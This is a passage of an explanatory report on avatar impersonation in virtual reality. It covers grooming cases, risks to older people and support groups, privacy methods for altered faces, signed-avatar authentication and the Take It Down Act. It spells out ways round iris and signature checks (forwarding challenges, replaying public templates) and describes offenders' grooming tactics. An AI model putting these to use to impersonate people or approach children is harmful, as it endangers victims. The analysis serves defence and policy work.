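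Parental controls were another point of disagreement. Meta's tools let parents adjust safety settings and see whom their child follows, but Sattizahn says Meta's own data showed that most people don't use them. Senator Ashley Moody, who sued Meta over harm to children when she was Florida's attorney general, said she had to ask her own child where to find the controls, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline.

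Some of what the witnesses described has since changed. Both had left Meta by the end of 2024, and much of their testimony concerned Horizon Worlds, the social app that Meta opened to teenagers after deciding in 2022 to lower its minimum age from 18. Meta (2026) announced that the app would leave its headsets that June, then partly reversed the decision. Sutrich reports in *Horizon Worlds is officially dead on VR* that existing worlds would stay playable in headsets, while new ones would be for phones only. Children can still meet people in virtual reality through other companies' apps, so the change probably moves the problem more than it reduces it.

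### Are children easier to deceive?

People often cite a 2009 experiment to show that children confuse virtual events with real ones. Researchers at Stanford University tested 55 preschool and elementary-school children, using made-up events such as swimming with whales. One group of children sat idle, a second imagined the event, a third wore headsets and watched a virtual version of another child, and a fourth wore headsets and watched virtual versions of themselves. The researchers questioned each child beforehand, immediately afterwards and about five days later.

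The preschoolers were equally likely to form false memories in all four groups, with or without the headset. Among the elementary-school children, those who had watched themselves and those who had only imagined the event both formed significantly more false memories than those who had sat idle.

The 55 children were split across two age groups and four conditions, leaving only about seven in each group. After a correction for uneven variation between the groups, the difference between watching oneself and sitting idle had a p-value of 0.03 immediately afterwards and 0.06 five days later. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headset had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so the evidence for a lasting effect is borderline.

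Savage told the senators that young children experience everything as real and may not remember later whether something happened in a headset. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that some children can come to remember an event that never happened, with or without a headset. This could matter after abuse, when a court has to rely on a child's account. Younger children are also more easily misled by false information about past events than older children and adults, so questioning a child can distort the account.

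The experiment didn't test whether children are worse at spotting an impostor, because no child had to decide who was behind an avatar. The finding about watching oneself suggests that someone could misuse a child's photorealistic double by showing the child things they had supposedly done, but this is a prediction from a small study with much cruder graphics.

Adults also set a low standard for comparison. In Yang and colleagues' VRChat experiment, 10 of the 12 adults who spoke with a hijacked interviewer suspected nothing. If every child had been fooled in the same situation, the children's rate would have been only 1.2 times as high:

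(12/12) / (10/12) = 1.2

When a deception already fools most adults, it can't fool children much more often, so any large difference between them would have to come from how they respond. An adult who receives a strange request may phone the person it seems to come from or ask a colleague. A child may not know that they can check, or may fear losing the headset. Savage gives the example of a twelve-year-old who tells no one about a sexual approach because she wants to keep using her headset.

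Children may also trust people sooner. Savage's research found that children considered someone they had met online a friend after only a few interactions. Thorn's *2022 Online Grooming Report* (2022), a survey of 1,200 people aged 9 to 17 by an American child-protection organisation, found that one in three said their closest friendships had formed online. A child who has never met a friend in person can't compare the avatar with a real face or ask at school about last night's conversation. An impostor who took over that friend's account would be very hard to catch.

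Children's vulnerability also depends on more than inexperience. In The University Network's *New Research Reveals Critical Dangers of the Metaverse for U.S. Youth*, Hinduja says that young people with emotional distress, low self-esteem or poor relationships with their parents are especially susceptible to grooming. If so, online safety lessons will help some children much less than a trustworthy adult would.

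### Grooming needs no lifelike face

Adults who groom children online often pretend to be young, using very simple disguises. A New York elementary school security guard met an 11-year-old girl on Roblox, where he first posed as a small boy who wanted to trade digital pets. Meigs Independent Press' *New York School Guard Sentenced To 30 Years for Grooming Michigan Girl* reports that he played with her three or four times before the relationship escalated. He then told her to install a separate messaging app, which she did on her grandmother's phone, and he groomed her for months.

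A 35-year-old Virginia man posed as a 17-year-old on TikTok using another person's pictures, sent sexual messages to a 15-year-old, and received 20 years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia, *Former Youth Pastor Sentenced for Attempted Sexual Exploitation of a Child*, 2026). In another Virginia case, a former university student who had posed as a teenager to prey on children was awaiting sentencing in November (Kavanagh, *Former ODU student who pretended to be teen*, 2026).

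The Roblox and TikTok cases took place on ordinary apps, and neither man is reported to have posed as someone the child knew; they only needed to seem young. In social VR, a cartoon avatar makes an adult seem young just as well as a stolen photograph does. Savage's point about adult-looking avatars also applies in reverse, since a child can't judge a user's age from how old the avatar looks. The main obstacle for an adult posing as a child is their voice, because people in headsets usually talk instead of typing. Voice-changing software of the kind used in the grandson frauds could disguise it.

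A photorealistic avatar would probably help an offender in two ways, though both are predictions. He could appear as a believable child who doesn't exist, or he could impersonate someone the victim already trusts, such as a cousin or a sports coach. Impersonating a trusted person could save him the months of persuasion that the Roblox offender went through, but the victim might mention the conversation to the real person. The offender would therefore have a strong reason to demand secrecy, so parents could tell children that a request for secrecy is a reason to check, whoever seems to be asking.

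The strongest reason to treat children differently is the severity of the possible harm. A successful deception at work will probably lead to a lost document or payment, while one aimed at a child may lead to sexual abuse. Faked sexual images of minors add to that danger, whether or not a headset is involved.

It is less certain whether abuse in a headset is worse than the same abuse on a phone. Savage argues that it is, because the child has a virtual body, sees and hears only the virtual world, and may feel someone whispering from behind. Some users also report physically feeling what happens to their avatar. In Sattizahn's survey, harm in virtual reality caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men, but the survey covered adults and did not compare virtual reality with phones or computers. Savage herself says the research on children is at an early stage.

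A parent in the same room may not notice any of this. Even when the television also shows the headset's picture, the parent sees a flat image while the child is surrounded by the scene.

### Older people and headsets in care

Wilson and colleagues mention healthcare and care for older people among the uses that photorealistic avatars could improve. A woman in a care home might put on a headset and see her daughter, who lives abroad, as if she were sitting beside her. Older people already lose unusually large sums to fraud on phones and computers, and an impostor with the daughter's face and voice could use such a visit to ask for money. Like the other risks in care described here, this is a prediction.

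Cognitive impairment could weaken people's defences against impersonation more than it makes them easier to deceive. Calling back and using a family password both depend on memory, and a person with dementia might also be unable to tell anyone afterwards what the impersonator wanted. The false-memory experiment with children can't show how dementia would affect these risks, because the two groups' memories fail for different reasons.

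Care homes could reduce the risk more easily than families of people who live alone. Staff could limit the headset to a short list of approved contacts and block payments on it. However, staff have access to the device and to relatives' details, and residents may share one headset. A carer who opened a relative's account on it could appear to a resident as that relative. An iris scan would prevent this if the relative had enrolled on a headset that required one.

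The case is harder when nobody intends theft. Wilson and colleagues note that the same technology could produce lasting digital counterparts that a program controls. A busy daughter might let a program control her avatar and chat with her mother every afternoon. The daughter has given permission, so this isn't avatar spoofing, but her mother may still believe her daughter visited. Some families would call this a kindness. It would also teach the mother to accept her daughter's avatar when her daughter isn't controlling it, which might make her even less likely to notice if someone stole it. At the least, the program should never be able to discuss money or medical decisions.

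### When a recognisable face is the danger

For some people, an accurate avatar is risky even when they control it themselves. Wilson and colleagues imagine an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting in a private virtual room, where everyone appears with their own face. A malicious participant takes a screenshot, finds a member's name by searching for the face online, and can then blackmail that person. A gay man in a country where he could be prosecuted, or a woman hiding from a violent former partner, could be identified in the same way.

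Wilson and colleagues say that such risks are disproportionately high for marginalised people, citing a 2022 review of privacy research by Sannon and Forte. The reasoning is stronger here than for children's supposed gullibility. The damage comes from how others react to the leaked fact, so two people can suffer the same leak and only one of them lose a job or a home.

Impersonation adds two dangers. An impostor who looked like a trusted member could join the group and hear what the others would never tell a stranger. An impostor could also attend using Daniel's face without his knowledge, and anyone who recognised it would conclude that he had a drinking problem. Daniel could deny it, but he would have to explain to his employer why people had seen him there.

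Cartoon avatars would hide the faces of a support group's members, but they are easy to copy and don't disguise how a person moves. The group therefore needs a way to confirm that a participant belongs there without revealing their name or face to everyone else in the room.

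## Two proposed defences: altered faces and signed avatars

Wilson and colleagues suggest that members of such a support group keep realistic avatars but slightly alter their faces. Each member's headset would change the identity code before sending it, so the app, the server and the other people in the room would never receive the real one. Family and trusted colleagues would still see the true face, in what the paper calls a secure environment. Those viewers need evidence of who is controlling the avatar, and other researchers have tried to provide it with digital signatures.

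### Turning a face by a chosen angle

Both of Wilson and colleagues' methods scale the numbers in an identity code so that they describe an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a sphere to its surface. Similar faces have arrows that point in nearly the same direction, and the angle between two arrows measures how different the faces are.

The simpler method, AvatarRotation, turns the owner's arrow by a chosen angle, θ:

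x′ = cos θ · x + sin θ · u

Here x is the original arrow, x′ is the altered one, and u is a random arrow at right angles to x. Suppose a face had only two numbers and Daniel's were (1, 0). Then u could only be (0, 1) or (0, −1). If the software picks the first and turns the arrow by 60 degrees:

x′ = 0.5 · (1, 0) + 0.87 · (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.87)

The new arrow still has length 1, so the decoder can draw it as a face. The expression code doesn't change, so the new face smiles when Daniel smiles.

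With two numbers, an attacker who knew the angle would have only two candidates for Daniel's real face. The face-image models in the study use 512 numbers, which leave too many possible directions to guess. But an attacker who sees several altered versions of the same person can average them to estimate the original. The random parts, u, tend to cancel out, and what remains lies along Daniel's original arrow unless the angle is exactly 90 degrees. Wilson and colleagues accept that repeated observations could reverse the method.

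They also warn against turning the arrow by 180 degrees, because anyone could turn it back. The paper doesn't mention that angles near 180 degrees have the same problem. If Daniel chooses 150 degrees, an attacker who flips the altered arrow gets one only 30 degrees from the original.

The test results suggest that this would work at least partly. With the face model GHOST, software for checking whether two pictures showed the same person was wrong 86% of the time at 150 degrees. Wilson and colleagues count a high error rate as good privacy. But an attacker could reverse every answer and be wrong only 14% of the time, slightly less often than when the new identity was completely random (17%). With the other model, SimSwap, reversing the answers would still leave an error rate of 41%. An owner who picks the largest available angle may therefore get less protection than the published scores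 imply.

### Drawing a new face at random

The second method, AvatarLDP, draws a new arrow from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its density at a possible new arrow, y, is:

f(y | x) = C(k) · exp(k x·y)

The product x·y is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so directions close to the real face are the most likely. The concentration, k, controls how much more likely they are. At k = 0 every direction is equally likely, and a large k keeps the new face close to the real one. C(k) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every x.

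The "LDP" in the name stands for local differential privacy. "Local" means that the user's own device adds the randomness, so nobody else has to be trusted with the original. A method A satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two identities x₁ and x₂ and any set of outcomes S:

Pr[A(x₁) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x₂) in S]

Suppose an attacker thinks an altered arrow is equally likely to have come from Daniel or from Mark. At ε = 1, seeing the arrow can make one of them at most 2.72 times as likely as the other, so the attacker can never be more than 73% sure which of them it came from. This limit holds however much computing power or outside information the attacker has.

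To find the ε that AvatarLDP achieves, divide the density for one identity by the density for the other. C(k) cancels:

f(y | x₁) / f(y | x₂) = exp(k (x₁ − x₂)·y)

Because y has a length of 1, the product (x₁ − x₂)·y can't exceed the straight-line distance between x₁ and x₂. The ratio is therefore at most exp(k × distance). Two arrows of length 1 are furthest apart when they point in opposite directions, at a distance of 2:

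worst-case ratio = exp(2k)

A guarantee of ε requires 2k = ε, or k = ε/2.

Wilson and colleagues instead set k equal to ε and describe the result as ε local differential privacy. By this calculation, the real guarantee is 2ε, so a setting labelled ε = 1 would let the attacker become 88% sure rather than 73%.

Wilson and colleagues rely on Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2021), *Differential Privacy for Directional Data*, for the proof. Weggenmann covers the same mechanism in a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Differential Privacy for Sequential and Directional Data*. He proves the bound of exp(k × distance), then divides ε by the largest possible distance to get the ordinary guarantee. Wilson and colleagues quote this rule but leave out the division when they define AvatarLDP. They also write that the angle between two arrows is never larger than the straight-line distance, but in fact it is never smaller.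 For opposite arrows, the angle is about 3.14 radians and the distance is 2.

Setting k equal to ε is correct for a weaker guarantee called metric privacy, which makes similar faces very hard to tell apart but gives less protection the more two faces differ. *Applying Directional Noise to Deep Learning* (2022) uses the same distribution for another purpose and describes its guarantee as metric privacy. Wilson and colleagues claim both kinds of privacy, and only the stronger claim needs correcting.

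The correction is easy and hardly changes the results at low values of ε, where the new face is already almost random. It matters more to a company that chooses a value of ε from the paper and advertises it as a guarantee.

### How often software still recognised the person

Wilson and colleagues tested both methods on a collection of 20,000 pictures of 1,000 celebrities. Face-recognition software compared each altered face with the collection and ranked the possible matches. With unaltered pictures, it put the right person first 98.13% of the time. With AvatarLDP at ε = 1 on the SimSwap model, that rate fell to 14.23%. Using a random identity gave 14.54%, so AvatarLDP had removed about as much identifying information from the identity code as it could.

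But 14% is still more than 100 times the success rate of guessing among 1,000 people. A random identity code contains nothing about the original person, so the remaining clues must reach the picture some other way. The face models also receive a description of the pose, expression and lighting, which should contain nothing about identity but does. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the fact that models of this kind don't fully separate identity from these other features. The privacy guarantee covers only the identity code, so it doesn't limit what an attacker can learn from the rest of the picture.

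The researchers also altered three-dimensional Codec Avatars of 256 people. This model's identity codes were too thinly spread for a random change to produce a recognisable face, so the researchers first compressed each code to 16 numbers. Based on the typical angles calculated from the distribution, the same k has a much weaker effect with 16 numbers than with 512.

| Setting (k) | Typical turn, 512 numbers | Face images matched first | Typical turn, 16 numbers | 3D avatars matched first |
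|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 0° | 84.50% | 0° | 98.05% |
| 50 | 84° | 23.61% | 31° | 87.50% |
| 10 | 89° | 16.17% | 61° | 20.31% |
| 1 | 90° | 14.23% | 86° | 3.91% |
| Random identity | 90° | 14.54% | 90° | 1.95% |

A setting of 50 hides most people on one system but hardly anyone on the other. A headset maker therefore can't copy a value of k or ε from one avatar system to another, and a user who sees only that value can't tell how well it will hide them.

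The 3D model leaks very little about identity, though Wilson and colleagues conclude that it leaks nothing. A random identity led to five correct matches out of 256, where guessing would produce about one. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

A bigger question is how the method would work for new users, since the test used the same 256 people whose avatars had trained the model. To turn the 16 numbers back into a full identity code, the software blends the codes of up to eight of these people. Someone's disguise could therefore resemble one of them, and that person might be blamed for what the wearer does. A larger and more varied set of faces would make that less likely.

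The altered face is also supposed to keep the user's broad appearance, such as age, race and gender, because people want avatars that feel like themselves. At the strongest privacy settings, it often doesn't. Software assigned the altered 3D avatar the same gender as the original person in 65% of cases at ε = 1, compared with 89% without alteration. For race, agreement fell from 79% to 51%. Some of these mismatches are classifier errors, since the labels don't always match even for unaltered avatars. Still, a woman who joins a women's support group with a strong privacy setting might appear there as a man.

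Wilson and colleagues argue that a service with millions of users could choose weaker settings, since each person would be harder to pick out. This is true if the attacker has no idea who the person might be. But an employer who suspects one of 30 employees, or a violent man looking for his former partner, has very few candidates to consider. People with the most to fear would therefore need the strong settings on a service of any size.

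### What an altered face can't prevent

Changing Daniel's face on his headset doesn't stop Mark from building an avatar from photographs already online, and FiCA needs only one photograph. Wilson and colleagues recognise this when they describe the risks, but later say AvatarLDP prevents adversaries from attempting to impersonate particular users. It prevents only attempts that depend on data the avatar system sent. The method helps most with people who have no public photographs, who are probably a minority of those worth impersonating.

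An altered avatar can become worth stealing. If the support group has known Daniel for a year by the same invented face, a thief who copies that face can deceive the group without knowing who Daniel is. Generating a new face for every visit would avoid this, but the other members would have to learn to recognise him each time. It would also weaken the privacy guarantee if an attacker could tell that the faces belonged to one account. The worst-case values of ε add up, so ten faces at ε = 1 would together guarantee only ε = 10.

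The method is also unsuitable for the meetings where impersonation is most profitable. An employee meeting her finance chief, for example, expects the avatar to look like the chief. Wilson and colleagues leave such meetings to authentication, which checks who the user is.

### Signing an avatar with an iris and a key

*A Secure Authentication Framework to Guarantee the Traceability of Avatars in Metaverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people's headsets check one another automatically. (This team, at Guizhou University in China, is not the one behind the hijacked interviewer in VRChat.) The scheme requires both a secret key and an iris scan, and it lets a trusted organisation find out later who was behind an avatar.

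That organisation, the identity provider, checks Daniel's identity when he registers. It then signs a token containing his public key, a pseudonym and a template of his iris. The token goes on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. The provider keeps the link between the token and Daniel's real name in a private database.

Daniel keeps his private key secret and uses it to produce signatures that anyone can check with the public key but nobody else can make. The scheme does this with a chameleon hash. An ordinary hash is a short fingerprint of a message, and finding a second message with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. With a chameleon hash, the holder of the private key can make any new message match an existing fingerprint, which proves that they have the key.

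In the formulas, g is a public starting value, x is the private key and y = g^(1/x) is the public key. The registered fingerprint is h. To sign a new message with the ordinary hash m′, Daniel's headset calculates:

R′ = (h / m′)^x

Anyone can then check whether:

e(h / m′, g) = e(R′, y)

The function e, called a pairing, lets people compare powers without knowing them. The x in R′ and the 1/x in y cancel, so the two sides agree only if the signer used the right key. Daniel needs just one registered fingerprint for all his avatars and iris scans.

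When he meets a colleague, the headsets exchange the following messages:

1. Daniel's headset sends his token and a signed description of his avatar.
2. The colleague's headset checks both signatures, the identity provider's and Daniel's, and sends back a random number as a challenge.
3. Daniel's headset scans his iris, hides the number in the processed scan as a watermark, and signs the result.
4. The colleague's headset extracts the number, compares the scan with the template in the token, and checks the signature.

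A longer version checks both people and sets up an encryption key for their conversation. It took under a second on a PC and a phone. Hiding the number in the scans barely affected the accuracy of iris recognition on two public collections of iris images. Yang and colleagues ran these tests as simulations, without a headset.

They designed the checks to stop three attacks. The messages they describe leave a way around each one, though they didn't test these workarounds.

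| Attack | Check that should stop it | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark copies the look of Daniel's avatar | Signature on the avatar's description | Mark signs the copy with his own key |
| Mark uses Daniel's headset | Fresh iris scan | Altered software sends the published template |
| Mark resends an old answer | New random number in each signed scan | Mark forwards a new answer from Daniel |

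In the first case, Mark registers under his own name, builds an avatar from Daniel's photographs and signs it. Every check succeeds because the avatar belongs to the holder of the token. The colleague is safe only if her headset has stored Daniel's token and warns her that Mark's is different. The identity provider could also refuse to approve an avatar that doesn't look like the person registering it, but that would rule out cartoon avatars and altered faces.

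The second workaround exists because the iris template is public. Suppose Mark has Daniel's headset and can change its software. He can take the template from the blockchain, add the challenge and have the headset sign both. The colleague's headset will find a match even though nobody has scanned an iris. An ordinary thief couldn't do this, and secure hardware that signs only live scans would prevent it. But the scheme's security would then depend more on that hardware than on the iris.

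Forwarding is the most worrying of the three because Mark doesn't need to have Daniel's headset. Any avatar can challenge any other, and the headset answers without its owner's approval. Mark could chat with Daniel in one room while pretending to be him in another. When a colleague's headset sends Mark a challenge, he forwards it to Daniel's headset and returns the signed answer. The fix is to include the challenger's identity in the signed answer, so that an answer meant for Mark doesn't work with anyone else.

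Putting an iris template on a permanent public record is also a serious privacy risk. Yang and colleagues say the exchange doesn't reveal who the user is, since the token contains only a pseudonym. But someone with another database of irises could search it for a match, and Daniel can't change his irises. The template would also link all the avatars he signs with that token.

Of the consumer avatars from Apple, Google and Meta, Apple's Persona is the closest to a signed avatar. Its optional iris check keeps the iris data on the headset, so there is no public template. But a colleague who meets the Persona has to trust Apple's check instead of verifying an answer herself.

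### Recognising someone from an earlier meeting

Most people who meet Daniel's avatar need to know that he is the same person they spoke to last week, not what his legal name is. *An Anti-disguise Authentication System Using the First Impression of Avatar in Metaverse* (2024) describes a system that stores a record of two avatars' first meeting and recalls it when they meet again. The system encrypts and signs the record so that an impostor can't replace it. This deals with the copied avatar in the table, since Mark's copy would have no shared history with the colleague. It can't help if Mark was already pretending to be Daniel when he first met the colleague.

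A newer scheme, *MoSign* (Che, Carr and colleagues, 2026), puts the proof into the avatar's movements. It addresses cases where anonymous users have to prove their identity to one person without revealing it to everyone else in the room. In the support group, Daniel could share a secret key with the organiser, and his avatar's movements would then contain a hidden signal that only she could read.

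The software describes the style of a movement with 256 positive or negative numbers, which it normally picks at random. With MoSign, the key and a fresh challenge from the organiser determine each number's sign, while its size stays random. The signs still look random to anyone without the key. The organiser's software uses the key to recover a 63-bit message. The basic check requires at least 47 correct bits, and a wrong key gets about half of the 63 right by chance.

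In tests on recorded movement, genuine users were accepted every time under good conditions, with a false acceptance rate of about one in 10,000. Software trained to detect the hidden signal did no better than guessing. The organiser doesn't need the raw movement data, because her software recovered 81% of the bits on average from a video of the avatar, more than the 75% that the basic check requires.

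The signal also didn't make users easier to identify. Software recognised 88.4% of 1,000 headset users from their ordinary movements, 3.4% after another program had disguised the movements, and 2.4% when MoSign was added to the disguise. Daniel needs the disguise as well as the signal, because the disguise provides the anonymity.

The main practical problem is delay, because the software must process a whole stretch of movement before sending any of it. In the standard version, the avatar moves almost ten seconds late. A shorter version cuts this to two seconds, which would still be awkward in a conversation. Che and colleagues also didn't ask people whether the marked movements look natural. The processing more than doubles how often a foot slides when it should be still, although most of the increase comes from rebuilding the movement rather than from the hidden signal.

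Under the standard settings, a replayed recording is accepted only if it is no more than 20 seconds old and answers the same challenge. Repeated guessing is more of a problem. An attacker with 64 attempts got through 1.7% of the time, so the organiser's software has to limit attempts. Che and colleagues leave out attacks that forward a live response, which they say affect any challenge-and-response system.

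### Stolen headsets and willing owners

MoSign proves that somebody has Daniel's key. If Mark steals an unlocked headset containing the key, the organiser's software will accept him. An iris scan before each use of the key would stop an ordinary thief, and repeating it during the meeting would catch someone who takes over after Daniel logs in. Daniel also needs a quick way to cancel a stolen key, and the people he meets need software that checks for cancelled keys.

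Signed scans don't stop an avatar's owner from letting someone else take a job interview. Daniel could pass every scan while a better-qualified friend controls the avatar from another device, because the scan proves only that Daniel's eye was in front of a camera, not that the movements and voice came from him. A headset could sign the movement data together with the scan, which would force the friend to use that headset. Software that compares the facial habits of whoever controls the avatar with Daniel's might also catch the switch, though it still makes many mistakes.

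If an owner willingly lets someone else use their avatar, signatures can at least make the owner answerable. In the Guizhou scheme, someone who reports an avatar sends the signed messages to the identity provider, which checks them and reveals the owner's name. If the interviewer later discovers the fraud, Daniel can't easily claim that a stranger copied his avatar.

The same power to reveal names is dangerous for people who depend on anonymity. The signed messages show that Daniel was there, but not that he did anything wrong. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the identity provider confirms that the messages are valid before it reveals the name. It would also need evidence of misconduct, or anyone who had met an avatar, including a stalker, could unmask its owner with a false complaint.

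In MoSign, by contrast, the organiser has the same key as Daniel, so she could have produced his proof herself, and it convinces only her. She can't use it to show Daniel's employer that he attended, but she also can't use it as proof for the police if he abuses another member. A support group would probably prefer MoSign's approach and a bank the Guizhou one, so a single system for all of mixed reality would serve one of them badly.

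### People who can't enrol

The Guizhou scheme excludes people who can't provide a usable iris scan, for example because they were born without irises or have lost both eyes. Others have no identity documents that the provider accepts, or have good reason not to give their documents to a company. Children may have no documents of their own. If a platform marks everyone else as verified, these people will look suspicious through no fault of their own.

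The platform therefore needs another way to verify users, which becomes the obvious target for an impostor. Mark only has to claim that the iris scanner isn't working. The fallback should be about as hard to abuse as the scan, such as a key that Daniel registered in person or confirmation from two colleagues who already know him. It also helps to show what the platform has checked instead of a single "verified" badge. A label such as "Known to your company since 2024" is useful to an employee and doesn't require an iris scan.

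### When an AI agent drives the avatar

All these checks assume that the avatar's rightful driver is a person. But Daniel may want an AI agent to attend a meeting for him, using his face and voice with his permission. His colleagues could then be misled about who is there, like the mother whose daughter sends a program to visit her. The agent would fail an iris check because it has no eyes, but it would pass a check that requires only a key, and that check wouldn't reveal that Daniel is absent.

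*Traceable AI-driven Avatars Using Multi-factors of Physical World and Metaverse* (2024) proposes giving the agent its own key. Daniel's identity record contains his iris data and the agent's public key, and he authorises the agent to sign for him. Others can then check that the agent is his and trace its actions to him. In tests, logging in, delegating, checking both sides and tracing took about a second. The scheme also aims to protect Daniel from false accusations, which matters more when software can act in his name without him present.

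In the 2026 workshop paper *Who Is There With Me?*, Zhang, Nam and Kim point out that existing checks mostly cover logins and devices. A colleague who later talks to Daniel's agent, or watches a recording of his avatar, gets little help in judging whether it represents him. They propose building one profile of how Daniel moves and talks, and using it both to recognise him and to make his agent behave like him. They haven't built or tested the system.

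Using one profile for both purposes seems unwise. A thief who stole it would have both the data needed to imitate Daniel and the standard the imitation has to meet. Zhang and colleagues recognise that this dual use increases the privacy risk and suggest keeping the matching on the user's device. That would reduce the chance of theft but not the damage if it happened. Even without a theft, an agent that moves exactly like Daniel could pass a movement check meant to confirm he is present.

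An agent's avatar should therefore carry a visible label, such as "Daniel's agent", which the platform adds and the agent can't remove. The delegation should also specify what the agent may do and when its permission ends. Somebody who hijacked the agent could do less damage if it could discuss a contract but not send it, and if its key expired after the meeting. A colleague who received a request outside those limits would know to phone Daniel.

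## The Take It Down Act and laws on a person's likeness

Headset makers can choose whether to use signed avatars and altered faces, but the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires many online platforms in the United States to remove sexual images published without the consent of the person they show. The Act also makes publishing such images a federal crime, whether they are real or faked. The offences took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, so their duty began on 19 May 2026.

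### What counts as a faked intimate image

The Act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person couldn't tell from an authentic one. Someone is identifiable if the image shows their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark.

The Act takes its definition of "intimate" from an older law, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. That definition covers bare genitals, a woman's bare nipple, sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. It doesn't list swimwear or other minimal clothing, which is what people wore in many of the pictures Grok made, so much of that abuse probably falls outside the Act. Prosecutors could argue that the Act covers the most extreme pictures, because explicit conduct includes "lascivious exhibition" of the pubic area.

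| | Forgery of an adult | Forgery of a minor |
|---|---|---|
| What prosecutors must prove | No consent, and either intended or actual harm | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse anyone sexually |
| Maximum prison term for publishing | 2 years | 3 years |
| Maximum for threatening to publish | 18 months | 30 months |

When the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the person hadn't voluntarily exposed the same thing in a public or commercial setting, and that what is depicted isn't a matter of public concern.

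The Take It Down Act's offence covering images of minors excludes child pornography because other federal laws already cover it. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, child pornography includes an image altered so that a recognisable child appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. For minors, the Act mainly extends the law to nude images that don't meet that definition.

Making or keeping a forgery isn't an offence under the Act. If Mark builds a sexual double of a colleague from her photographs and looks at it alone, he hasn't broken it. He would break it if he threatened to publish pictures of the double to intimidate her.

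Even if Mark published them, the Take It Down Act wouldn't let her sue him. The older law lets a victim claim $150,000 in fixed damages, but Congress wrote it in 2022 for people whose own body appears at least partly in an image, so Mark's lawyer could argue that a generated body isn't hers.

### The 48-hour duty

The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' own content, such as messages, videos or games. It also applies to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery. Email providers, internet access providers and most services that choose their own content are exempt.

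The person shown, or someone authorized to act for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, states a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. In its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, the FTC threatens penalties of $53,088 per violation and advises platforms to accept requests from people without an account, which would help someone whose double appears in a virtual world they have never visited.

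VRChat almost certainly meets the definition, because its users build both the worlds and the avatars. The FTC's letter lists messaging and gaming platforms among the covered services and mentions livestreams as a place intimate content might appear. Virtual offices are harder to classify. ZwillGen, an American law firm, thinks the duty could extend to collaboration tools, depending on how the FTC interprets the Act. Apple and Meta received compliance reminders, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, but each company runs many services, so the reminders don't settle whether a FaceTime call between two Personas counts as a forum.

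### Enforcement up to December 2026

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. The Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed his victims with calls, messages and posts. In September a court sentenced him to 15 years, according to *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). He had also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so his sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for violating the Act alone.

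Two men arrested in May 2026 allegedly published faked sexual images on a larger scale. The Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Cornelius Shannon posted at least 360 albums of about 90 women, and that Arturo Hernandez posted about 113 albums of some 50 women, including private individuals. In June 2026, US authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of images and videos. This was the first domain seizure under the Act, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French police arrested a suspect in a parallel investigation.

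The FTC enforces the removal duty, and its known steps have been milder. It opened a complaints website, described in its announcement that enforcement had begun (FTC, 2026). It also wrote to 12 sites that offer to "nudify" photographs (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026). The FTC told the sites that its letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited people to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline. None of these steps imposed a penalty, so it is too early to tell how strictly the agency will apply the deadline.

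### Wrongful removal and encrypted services

A platform that receives a doubtful request has little reason to refuse it. The Act protects the platform from claims over a good-faith removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful, while wrongly leaving an image online could bring a fine. Suppose the platform thinks a request has only a 1% chance of being valid. The expected penalty for ignoring it could be as high as:

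0.01 × $53,088 ≈ $531

The FTC won't catch every violation and impose the maximum penalty, but careful review costs money and deleting a picture costs almost nothing, so platforms still have a reason to delete without checking. Someone could exploit this to remove consensual pornography or a news photograph they dislike. The Take It Down Act lacks the protections in US copyright law, which lets users contest a takedown with a counter-notice and penalises knowingly false claims. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises Congress for passing the Act with minimal debate despite free-speech and due-process concerns.

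The Act partly addresses this criticism, since a request needs a signature and a good-faith statement, and platforms only have to comply "reasonably". Supporters can also argue that delay is harmful, because more than a quarter of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's Grok sample were still online on 15 January 2026. That is a good argument for a short deadline, but it doesn't justify the lack of an appeal. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline and let the person who posted the image contest its removal afterwards.

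State laws also left a gap for a federal law to fill. Every state has some protection against non-consensual intimate imagery, but many states' laws don't cover images made with AI, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the association of state attorneys general (NAAG). The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from the campaign group NCOSE, cites the domain seizures as evidence that the law is working. But those seizures relied on the criminal offences, so they don't address the complaint about takedown requests. Platforms might still challenge the removal duty in court, because the First Amendment can protect their decisions about what to host, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media*.

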